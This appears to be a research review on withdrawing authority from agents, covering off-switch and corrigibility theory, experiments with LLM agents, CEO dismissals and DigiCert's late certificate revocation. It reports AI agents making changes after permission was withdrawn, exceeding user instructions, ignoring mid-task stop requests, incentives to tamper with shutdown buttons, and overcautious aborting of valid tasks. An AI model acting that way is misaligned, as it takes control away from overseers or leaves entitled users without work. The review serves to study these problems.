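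The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has some code that deletes files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

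| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So in this example, even a perfectly rational user who shares the assistant's goals is better off if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

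If the assistant told the user which code it has, the user could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But an AI agent that has read 10,000 supplier documents can't pass them all on to a busy manager in a usable form. They also prove that limited communication can make an assistant defer less than no communication would. Giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can also make the assistant defer less.

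### Corrigibility

An agent in the off-switch game accepts correction only when it calculates that doing so is better. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) sought a more dependable agent in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such a system should tolerate changes and shutdown, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it.

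They argue that uncertainty about human values isn't enough to make an AI system accept being turned off. A system programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would learn from people's reactions, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

They studied the simplest form of correction, a shutdown button, and set five requirements for the agent's goals:

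- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to.
- It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it does its normal job.

A reward for shutting down doesn't meet these requirements unless it is exactly the right size. If the agent expects a reward of 10 from its normal work and 2 from shutdown, it gains by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

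A technique called utility indifference adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same value from shutdown as from continuing. The agent will then shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, and it won't give up any reward to change the chance of that happening. But it also won't give up any reward to make sure that the agents it creates can be shut down. If connecting a new helper agent to the manufacturer's revocation system took an extra second, a purchasing agent designed this way would skip the step.

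Indifference can also give an agent a reason to interfere with its own shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and its goals make it plan as if the button will stay unpressed. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, an unpressed button means heads, so it expects 10, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of the coin toss.

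Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a solution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes one that replaces the single reward with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. No gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher goal. The paper proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game, so it avoids the problem that Garber and colleagues found. Over many rounds, the design limits the probability of a violation even if the agent has learned each goal imperfectly.

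*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent has an off switch and can tamper with its own rewards. This is a strong argument for separating the goals. But common ways of training language models combine all their norms into one learned score, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those models, and experiments are needed to find out how they respond when authority is withdrawn.

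### When an owner withdraws approval mid-task

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a factual notice, and some had a tool to check the current status.

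Nothing blocked unauthorised changes in these runs. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority, out of 36 runs unless otherwise noted.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
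| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

The first column doesn't measure disobedience, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no way to find out that its authority had been withdrawn. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools for reading records. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9, because they either didn't check the records or didn't act on what they saw.

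A notice nearly eliminated unauthorised completions by the three stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed all 72 of their runs in which nothing changed, so they weren't simply refusing to work. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, it sent the final change together with the preparatory step, so the notice could not have arrived in time. Santos-Grueiro also compared matched runs in which the notice came before any attempt at the change. Unauthorised completions fell from 14 to 3 across Qwen's 22 pairs and from 32 to 8 across Gemma's 32 pairs.

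The two strongest performers behaved differently with the status tool. GPT-5.6 Sol usually checked it and then complied. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked it in only a third of its runs, so most of its failures probably came from not checking. A manufacturer that relies on an agent to look up its own permissions could therefore get very different results after switching models, even if both models obey a notice.

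In a second experiment, the models again knew about a status command but didn't check it first. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each fixed software bugs and had to publish the result. In 12 runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live product. No agent checked before its first attempt, and the release service refused all 12 attempts. In 11 of these runs, the agent then published to a separate test version, as its instructions allowed. In the remaining run, it stopped. In the 12 runs where the agent could see the revocation, it always used the test version.

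The agents were less consistent at finding a permitted alternative in the original 18 tasks. Santos-Grueiro repeated these tasks with a check that blocked unauthorised changes. In 42 runs per model, the agent could recover by, for example, completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30 of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. An agent that stops safely may therefore still leave much useful work undone.

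A simplified test shows why counting only violations can mislead. The models saw an explicit warning that a required fact was no longer valid, then had to go ahead or abort. In 215 such cases, Gemma and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never went ahead, while GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 4 and Qwen in 207. But GPT-5.6 Sol also aborted all 54 control cases, in which nothing was wrong, because it would not go ahead without rechecking facts, which the test didn't allow. Claude Sonnet 5.5 aborted 32 of the 54.

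A test that measures only whether the agent finished the job can miss that it acted without permission. On three customer service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. GPT, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and Gemma made the change anyway in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks.

These results come from a small set of artificial tasks, and Santos-Grueiro ran each service task only once per condition. The instructions also stated the approval rule clearly, which a manager might not do in practice. Anthropic's systems refused some of Claude Fable 5's requests under their cybersecurity rules, so its totals exclude those runs. The figures are good evidence that a timely notice helps, but they don't show how often deployed agents act on authority that has been withdrawn.

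Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody has withdrawn any of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that agents did something outside the user's instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. This difference doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, since an agent may be more likely to ask when it is already being careful.

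### A request to stop halfway through

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether an AI agent would stop when told to partway through a task. The agent had to log in to a server and report on the server's disk space, memory and workload. After its first or second command, it received a message to stop, run no further commands and explain what it had done. The message appeared either at the end of the command's output or directly in the conversation.

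GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never obeyed the stop request in 40 runs. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, enough to finish the job. They never mentioned the request when it was in the command output. Putting it in the conversation, where it was easier to notice, led them to acknowledge it in all 20 runs, often after finishing, but did not make them stop. Munirathinam also cites earlier tests in which some models resisted being shut down before they had finished a task.

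Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs of the same task, even though the message was in the command output. GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. All three models are old by late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models would do, but they do show that models can respond very differently to an identical request.

The models were more likely to comply if they had not yet started the task. When the server displayed a login notice prohibiting automated access, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs when it was told in its instructions that the owner had authorised the check.

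These halts failed much more often than the notices in Santos-Grueiro's study. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the requests also differed. Santos-Grueiro's agents knew from the start that they needed current approval, and they learned from the notice that they had lost it. Munirathinam's agents had a harmless job from their user and then read an unexpected order to stop. An agent has some reason to distrust such an order when it appears in a tool's output, because attackers also plant instructions there. A principal can make a real order easier to recognize by telling the agent in advance who may stop it and what a genuine stop message looks like.

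Munirathinam also built an interceptor, a program that scans everything the agent's tools return and ends the run as soon as it finds a stop message. It ended all 120 runs with a stop message across six models on a simulated task, and none of the 60 runs without one. Without the interceptor, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

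The score is perfect by design, because the program doesn't give the model another turn. The test mainly confirms that the interceptor works with different models' ways of calling tools. The interceptor can't stop an agent that runs outside the program, or one whose tools never return the message. Within those limits, it removes the need to predict how a particular model will respond.

### Suspending only the affected work

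An interceptor ends the whole run, but a withdrawal often affects only part of an agent's work. Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent has prepared three orders. The steel order depends on one supplier's safety certificate, the bolt order could go to that supplier or another, and the packaging order is unrelated. If the certificate is withdrawn, the agent should suspend the steel order, keep the other two, and resume the steel order only if the supplier gets a valid certificate again.

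*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested three small open models on 350 invented scenarios of this kind. Each scenario listed which actions depended on which facts and permissions, then reported changes, and the model had to choose a response for every action. Each model ran every scenario with three versions of the instructions, making 3,150 runs in total. Only one run had the correct response for every action.

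The models almost never suspended the right actions. Under one version of the instructions, Qwen2.5-3B suspended 33 of the 754 actions that lost their support across the scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B suspended 26 and Llama-3.1-8B suspended none. Qwen2.5-7B proposed fewer forbidden actions than the others, mainly because it more often asked for verification or declined, but it also got less useful work done. All three models did badly when someone revoked a grant that another agent's grant depended on, so they would be poor at tracing a cascade of revocations.

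Abouzahra then trained Qwen2.5-3B on examples of correct decisions. The share of affected actions it suspended rose from at most 5% to between 63% and 86%, depending on the set of scenarios. But the trained model flagged none of the 284 fake grants of authority. Before training, it had flagged 202 of them, along with hundreds of events that it should not have reported. Another version, trained without examples of actions that had a second source of support, wrongly suspended 26 of 34 such actions. In the example, it would probably have cancelled the bolts as well as the steel.

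Under the benchmark's rules, an agent should also obey an unverified order to stop, but it should never accept an unverified offer of more authority. This is sensible when a pause does little harm, but it means anyone who can message the agent could halt its work.

The models in this test have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and a strict limit on the length of their answers may have caused some of the errors. The scenarios were easier than real work in one respect, because they listed every dependency. A real purchasing agent would first have to discover that the steel order relied on the certificate. When Abouzahra added a simulated gate that blocked forbidden actions, none went through, but the models still made the same choices. A manufacturer using models like these should therefore have a separate program work out which orders to suspend.

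## Why do principals often fail to revoke?

A principal may keep an agent despite having good evidence against her, the legal right to dismiss her and a system that would shut her out within seconds. Some principals lack the information to act, and others have deliberately made the authority hard to withdraw. But many could revoke it and don't, because they decide that the disruption would do more harm than keeping the agent.

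### Authority on loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) point out in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision inside a company, and no contract can prevent this. If the owner of a manufacturer tells its buyer that she can choose the steel supplier, she has to judge whether the owner will keep that promise. Finding a better supplier may take her weeks, and she has little reason to spend them if the owner is likely to overrule her.

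The manufacturer will keep its promise if breaking it would cost more than one bad decision. Suppose the buyer's extra effort is worth $6,000 a year, and she would stop making it for good once the manufacturer had overruled her. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, as in the deterrence condition, overruling her costs the manufacturer

0.9·6,000/(1 − 0.9) = $54,000.

It will therefore accept a choice of supplier that loses it $20,000, but overrule one that would lose it $80,000. If it expects to close the factory soon and values next year's dollar at only 50 cents, the most it will accept losing falls to $6,000. The buyer can work this out too, so in a factory that is about to close, she won't believe the promise or make the effort.

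The manufacturer doesn't interfere with the buyer because it values her future effort, which is the deterrence condition with the roles reversed. An owner who lets a $20,000 mistake stand could be making a sensible investment in future effort, even if doing so looks weak.

The temptation to interfere also depends on what the boss knows, since bosses are tempted to reject bad proposals only if they can tell which ones are bad. Baker and colleagues conclude that information affects decisions by changing this temptation as well as by helping people choose.

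A principal can make revoking authority less damaging by announcing exceptions in advance. If the manufacturer says from the start that it will review every contract over $50,000, it doesn't break a promise by reviewing one. Residents in the Baltimore trauma unit seldom objected when a surgeon took over, partly because everyone expected it.

Overruling an AI agent probably doesn't discourage it. A model that starts each task with no memory of the last one can't lose motivation because somebody overruled it last week. The manufacturer can cut such an agent's spending limit on Monday and restore it on Friday without making it less motivated, although the employees who work with it may find the changes annoying.

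### Do people work less when someone restricts them?

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested for a related drawback in the laboratory. Each agent had 120 points and chose how many to give to a principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so a principal who expected selfishness would impose the minimum.

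| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when the principal left the agent free | Average gift when the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 still left principals better off on average, because it made selfish agents give enough to offset what the others held back. Lower minimums offended agents without forcing them to give much.

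Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums three times, using 364 students, and reported results that "largely conflict" with the original. They added a fourth repetition before publishing the paper in 2012, bringing the total to 476 students. They confirmed that hidden costs existed but found them usually too small to make the minimum counterproductive.

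Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* (Landry, Lange and colleagues) used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little evidence that explicit rewards and punishments backfire. A manager who avoids all restrictions for fear of resentment is therefore probably too cautious. But the principals in the laboratory experiments restricted a stranger before the work began. Taking authority away from someone who has held it for years may cause more resentment, which these experiments don't measure.

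### Why boards keep poor chief executives

A company's board can dismiss the chief executive and has a lot of information about the company's results, yet boards seldom use this power. The economist Lucian Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that boards of large American companies fire about 2% of their chief executives each year.

*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) uses boards' firing decisions to estimate how reluctant they are to dismiss a chief executive. In its model, a board gradually learns how able its chief executive is, and dismisses him when it expects a successor to add more value than the change would cost. If a board keeps an executive when a successor would probably be worth $150 million more to the company, it must be acting as if the change would cost more than that. The model matches the low rate of dismissals only if the average board acts as if a dismissal would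 cost shareholders at least $200 million.

Taylor attributes most of that amount to entrenchment, not to money that shareholders would lose. Entrenchment protects an executive from dismissal even when shareholders would benefit. Directors may dislike the stress of a dismissal, for example, or not want to lose a friend and business ally. In the interview, Taylor put the total much higher, at $1.3 billion, of which only about $300 million was a real cost such as severance pay, recruitment and upheaval. The dollar amount is uncertain, but Taylor attributes most of it to entrenchment in both accounts.

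Taylor's model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and shareholder value would rise by 3%. But Taylor found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies, perhaps because their directors worry more about their public reputations.

Shareholders may also have good reason to accept some entrenchment. Taylor cites research finding that dismissed chief executives who went on to run another company typically moved to one 90% smaller. A talented candidate may therefore turn down a job with an impatient board, or take it and avoid risky projects.

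In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) suspect that many CEO dismissals are hidden. A board and a departing executive usually both want the departure to look voluntary, and researchers' usual methods tend to count any departure near retirement age as voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen therefore set aside the official reasons and estimated how many of 2,727 departures from listed American companies between 1993 and 2011 would not have happened if the company's shares had done well.

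In one version of their estimate, a chief executive in the best-performing tenth of companies had a 7.7% chance of leaving in a given year, which they assume had nothing to do with performance. In the worst-performing tenth, the chance was 18.7%. The chance that poor performance would end an executive's tenure there is therefore

(0.187 − 0.077)/(1 − 0.077) ≈ 0.12.

The division allows for executives who would have left that year anyway. Across all companies, this method attributes 38% of departures to poor performance. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even at the best companies, gives 55%. Earlier studies typically classed between 13% and 21% of departures as forced.

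The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Taylor counts dismissals by boards. Jenter and Lewellen also count early retirements caused by bad results, whether or not anyone forced them, but exclude dismissals over personal scandals. If most of the additional departures are disguised dismissals, Taylor's figure of 2% is too low and boards are less reluctant than the model implies. If most are real resignations, boards may be as reluctant as Taylor thought, but shareholders still get a new chief executive.

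Jenter and Lewellen's evidence that performance matters is persuasive, but even in the worst-performing tenth of companies, more than four in five chief executives kept their jobs through the year. Some of them were probably unlucky rather than bad. Boards gave most weight to the last three or four years, and new results affected their opinion of an executive almost as much after ten years in the job as at the start. This suggests that ability is hard to judge or changes over time, so a slow dismissal may reflect honest doubt as well as friendship.

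Boards may also have become more willing to act. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, from exechange, a commercial service that tracks executive departures, lists 48 forced exits in 2017 and 134 in 2024. These are counts, so they can't be compared directly with Taylor's 2% rate.

### DigiCert's missed deadline

DigiCert issues digital certificates, which browsers accept as proof that they have reached the real website. In July 2024, it was required to revoke thousands of certificates within a day. It had prepared its systems to do so, but it took five days. Thousands of organisations relied on those certificates. Principals also face this problem, although the websites were not DigiCert's agents because they did not act for it.

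Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert checks that the customer controls the web address, for example by asking the customer to publish a random code in the address's technical records. Since 2019, one version of this check had sometimes omitted an underscore required before the code. Industry rules give a certificate issuer 24 hours to revoke any certificate based on an unreliable check. DigiCert (2024) told customers, "No extensions or delays are permitted."

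The fault affected 83,267 website certificates. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's report on the delay, gives the following times.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke the certificates within 24 hours |
| 30 July, 19:01 | A US federal court in Utah forbids it to revoke those of one customer, Alegeus Technologies |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow up to 120 hours for all affected certificates |
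| 30 July, 22:36 | The original deadline passes |
| 3 August, 20:47 | DigiCert confirms that it has revoked all 83,267 |

*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) quotes the court filing of Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefits. Alegeus said it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally required much more than 24 hours' notice. According to *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the CA/B Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, Alegeus also argued that millions of people could be harmed, while DigiCert would lose nothing by waiting a week.

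The court granted a temporary restraining order about an hour after Alegeus applied, before DigiCert could respond. The order was meant to preserve the existing situation for seven days or until a judge heard both sides, whichever came first. heise online's *DigiCert* says the court treated the revocation as a breach of contract, but a temporary order doesn't settle whether it was one. DigiCert says its terms of use were part of the contract and gave it the right to revoke. Alegeus had given the court the main agreement without those terms.

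The order covered only 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand, so it can't explain the whole delay. DigiCert had been refusing every request for more time and had kept no record of which customers had a strong case. When it then accepted that some did, requests came in faster than staff could assess them. It postponed the revocation for everyone except customers who had already replaced their certificates. Google's Chrome team had told DigiCert that it couldn't grant exceptions, but that the delay alone would not be grounds for enforcement.

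On 2 August, DigiCert and Alegeus jointly asked the court to lift the order, and it did so the next day. DigiCert's lawyers gave inconsistent accounts of whether the company revoked Alegeus's certificates before or after the order was lifted. No court ruled on whether Alegeus could have permanently stopped the revocation.

People also disagreed about how dangerous the fault was. DigiCert described the chance of a random code matching a real web address as practically negligible. A commenter on its first incident report replied that this missed the main risk. Some services let the public create web addresses under the service's name, and rely on the underscore to stop them from obtaining certificates they shouldn't have. The disruption from revoking was easier to see. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) that websites and other services might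 be interrupted. When people have only a few hours to decide, they tend to give more weight to a visible loss than to an uncertain one.

In response to the case, Palmer (2025), in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, suggested two ways to make revocation harder to delay. One was a deadline too short for any customer to reach a court, and the other was automatic exclusion from browsers for any issuer that revoked late. A shorter deadline would prevent delay but cause more sudden outages. Automatic exclusion could force an issuer to choose between disobeying a court and losing its business. Another participant in the discussion said it was unethical to pressure people into ignoring the law.

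It would be better to make certificates easier to replace. DigiCert blamed the delay mainly on customers who still replaced theirs by hand. If software could install a new certificate in minutes, few customers would have a reason to sue. But some customers who used automation still couldn't meet the 24-hour deadline.

### When nobody else can do the job

Revocation can also become more disruptive over time. Suppose the manufacturer gives its ordering to an AI agent and keeps its human buyer as a backup. In the first year, she could take over within a day. By the third year, she has left, nobody else knows the suppliers, and the suppliers have closed their telephone order desks. The manufacturer still has the right to revoke the agent's authority, but doing so would now stop its factory.

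Under the earlier decision rule, p > B/(B + H), the more a principal would lose by stopping a good agent, the stronger the evidence it needs before revoking. If the harm from leaving a bad agent in place stays at $90,000, the evidence the manufacturer needs changes as follows:

| Situation | Loss from stopping a good agent | Probability of misconduct that justifies revocation |
|---|---|---|
| The human buyer can take over tomorrow | $10,000 | 10% |
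| The manufacturer has to hire and train a buyer | $90,000 | 50% |
| The suppliers also accept orders only from software | $810,000 | 90% |

In the last situation, the manufacturer would rationally keep an agent that was probably defrauding it. The threat of revocation would also weaken. A human buyer who knew that the factory couldn't run without her would have less reason to refuse a supplier's commission, because she could expect to keep her job even if the manufacturer found out.

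Each step towards this position can be reasonable. The manufacturer saves a salary by dismissing a reserve buyer who has nothing to do, and a supplier saves money by closing a desk that nobody phones. But to stay able to revoke, the manufacturer has to pay for capacity that looks idle. Suppose that spending $20,000 a year on a part-time buyer, who places some of the orders by hand, would cut the loss from $810,000 to $90,000. This would be worth the money if the chance of needing to replace the agent in any year were above about 2.8%. Narrowing also helps, because a manufacturer that can withdraw the agent's authority over steel alone doesn't need to replace all the agent's work at once.

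### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over most of this work, institutions could function with less and less regard for what people want. People might keep their votes and property but lose much of the influence that comes from being needed.

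The argument doesn't require any AI system to rebel. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals. The losses can also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the law, making it harder for voters to limit automation. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and catastrophic for humanity.

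One objection is that people can control institutions without working in them. Pensioners vote, and shareholders own companies they have never visited. Another is that people could ask trustworthy AI systems to warn them about a loss of influence and help them respond. That would help, but it may not solve the competitive problem. An AI agent that faithfully served one manufacturer might advise it to automate as fast as its rivals, even if all the manufacturers would prefer to slow down together.

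The argument about dependence seems strong to me, because principals can easily keep the legal right to revoke while becoming too dependent on the agent to use it. It is much less certain that this will happen across a whole society and become irreversible. That prediction assumes that AI will replace people in nearly every role that gives them influence, and that people won't use their remaining political power in time.

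### Practising revocation

An organisation that has never cut off an AI agent has little idea what problems doing so would cause. DigiCert's customers discovered their own weaknesses only after the countdown to revocation had begun. Some thought the warning email was phishing, and others missed the notice in their accounts because they didn't log in during the five days. DigiCert itself had taken about 20 hours from its first public report to identify the affected certificates and start notifying customers.

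Afterwards, DigiCert trained more staff to extract this information and set a target of doing so within six hours, at any time of day or night. In its first unannounced test, the team met the target without help from the company's compliance experts, and DigiCert planned further tests every month. These tests cover only finding the certificates, not whether customers could now replace them in time.

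To revoke an AI agent's authority, a company must likewise find the agent's credentials and replace its work. The Akhter brothers' employer failed at the first of these. A manager who says in a survey that the company can shut off its AI agents may be thinking only of stopping the program.

The manufacturer could get better evidence from a drill, in which it withdraws its purchasing agent's permission on a quiet day without warning the people who rely on it. It would then time how long suppliers kept accepting the agent's orders and how long an employee took to place the next order by hand. If the agent lost access in two minutes but nobody could order steel for three weeks, the manufacturer should train a buyer before paying for faster revocation software.

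## Does revocation work without monitoring?

A drill can show that the manufacturer is able to cut off its purchasing agent within two minutes, but it can't show when the manufacturer should do so. To judge that, someone has to find out what the agent has been doing.

Stopping an agent requires the least information. The manufacturer can dismiss its buyer without ever having looked at her orders, and she then can't place another. But without monitoring, it has no reason to dismiss this buyer rather than another, or to do it this month. If she steals $2,000 a month, she can continue until something else ends her authority. A one-year term would limit the theft to $24,000, because it expires regardless of what the manufacturer knows. It would also end an honest buyer's authority, and the theft could continue if the manufacturer renewed the thief's term without checking her record.

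Deterrence fails completely without information, because under the deterrence condition the threat works only if misconduct makes dismissal more likely.

Replacing buyers without monitoring them doesn't help either. If a fifth of current buyers and a fifth of new recruits are dishonest, replacing every buyer leaves the dishonest share at 20%. But if an audit catches half of the dishonest buyers and never accuses an honest one, replacing only those it catches cuts the share to 12%.

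### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model shows how a principal can keep all of its formal authority and still have very little real authority.

Suppose the manufacturer needs a steel supplier. Some candidates would be disastrous, and at first neither the manufacturer nor its buyer knows which. The best supplier is worth $100,000 to the manufacturer. The buyer's favourite, which she may prefer for its pleasanter sales staff, is worth $60,000 to the manufacturer on average. If the manufacturer has investigated the market, it overrules her and picks the best supplier. If it hasn't, rejecting her proposal would mean choosing blindly or going without steel, so it accepts the proposal and the decision is effectively hers.

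Let E be the chance that the manufacturer identifies the best supplier itself, and e the chance that the buyer finds her favourite. Before the cost of investigating, the decision is worth, in thousands of dollars,

100·E + 60·(1 − E)·e.

If the manufacturer doesn't investigate and the buyer's chance of success, e, is 0.8, this comes to $48,000. An investigation with a one in four chance of success (E = 0.25) would raise it to $61,000 if the buyer searched as hard as before. But she searches less if she expects the manufacturer to overrule her. If her chance of success falls to 0.8·(1 − E), or 0.6, the value rises only to $52,000. An investigation that costs $10,000 would then lose money, though it would look worthwhile to a manufacturer who assumed she would search just as hard.

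| Chance that the manufacturer finds the best supplier | Chance that the buyer finds her favourite | Value if her favourite is worth $60,000 | Value if her favourite is worth $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | $48,000 | $72,000 |
| 25% | 60% | $52,000 | $65,500 |
| 50% | 40% | $62,000 | $68,000 |
| 100% | 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In the last column, a little supervision is worse than none, even if it costs nothing. The buyer wants almost the same thing as the manufacturer, and supervising her discourages her from looking.

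Aghion and Tirole explain why this differs from the deterrence condition, in which better detection always helps. With embezzlement or tax evasion, both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, so closer watching improves conduct. In their model, however, the agent must discover something that neither side knows yet. The manufacturer can therefore check its buyer's payments closely and still leave the choice of supplier to her.

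Their model also implies that a firm should give each boss slightly more subordinates than she can properly supervise. Nobody would believe her if she simply promised not to interfere, but overload makes the promise credible because she has no time to interfere. Urgency has a similar effect, since a boss who must decide today is more likely to approve whatever proposal she is given.

The principal may also depend on the agent for information. A buyer who expects to get her way, and who would dislike the manufacturer's choice, has a reason to withhold what she knows, because a better-informed manufacturer is more likely to overrule her. The buyers who most need checking may therefore be the ones who tell the manufacturer the least.

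### Letting other people raise the alarm

The principal can leave the monitoring to others. The US Congress can't follow everything that federal agencies do, and in 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways it oversees them. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, as it does in annual budget hearings. With a "fire alarm", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses both terms.

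Patrols are more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single act. Suppose the manufacturer inspects 5% of orders at random and always recognises a crooked one. A buyer who places 20 crooked orders in a year has a 64% chance of being caught, but a buyer who places a single, very large crooked order has a 5% chance. To catch large crooked orders too, the manufacturer can inspect every large order and sample the rest.

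A fire alarm would rely on people who already have relevant information. The manufacturer could tell losing bidders the winning price and give them a number to call. A supplier that lost to a higher bid knows the market and has a strong motive to complain.

A supplier that complains also has a motive to lie, so the manufacturer still has to investigate. Some misconduct gives nobody a reason to complain, such as when the buyer slightly overpays every supplier in return for gifts. Groups with money and lawyers are also more likely to be heard than scattered individuals who have each lost a little.

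Alarms can also come late. In 2014, news outlets and an inspector general reported that some US veterans' health facilities had long waits and that veterans had died while on the waiting lists. Congress investigated and passed legislation, but people had come to notice the problem because patients had died.

Somebody also has to respond to the alarm, and each member of Congress may prefer to leave that work to a colleague. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement between scholars who equate delegation to experts with abdication and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent it. Some evidence supports a moderate position. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein) found that agency infractions were 18.5% less likely to recur if a congressional hearing had covered them. But Congress chooses which infractions get a hearing, so it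 may have picked those that agencies were more willing to fix.

### The Maghribi traders

Merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean had to trust agents they couldn't see. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt. A Maghribi trader in Fustat (Old Cairo) might send goods to another in Palermo to sell for him. The Palermo agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

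Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders controlled their agents through a coalition whose members hired only one another, shared news of cheating and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheat later traded through agents, they could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

Merchants can make up for poor detection by jointly threatening to drop any agent who cheats one of them. Suppose an agent works for ten merchants, and each relationship is worth the same to him. If he is caught cheating one merchant, he loses one relationship if only that merchant drops him, but ten if they all do. A 5% chance of being caught then deters him as much as a 50% chance would if only the victim dropped him.

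In Greif's model, a merchant does better not to hire an agent who has cheated another member, even if the agent never cheated him. The other members will avoid a known cheat however he behaves in future, so he has less to lose by cheating again and would need higher pay to stay honest than an agent with a clean record. Each merchant therefore joins the boycott out of self-interest, and nobody has to enforce it.

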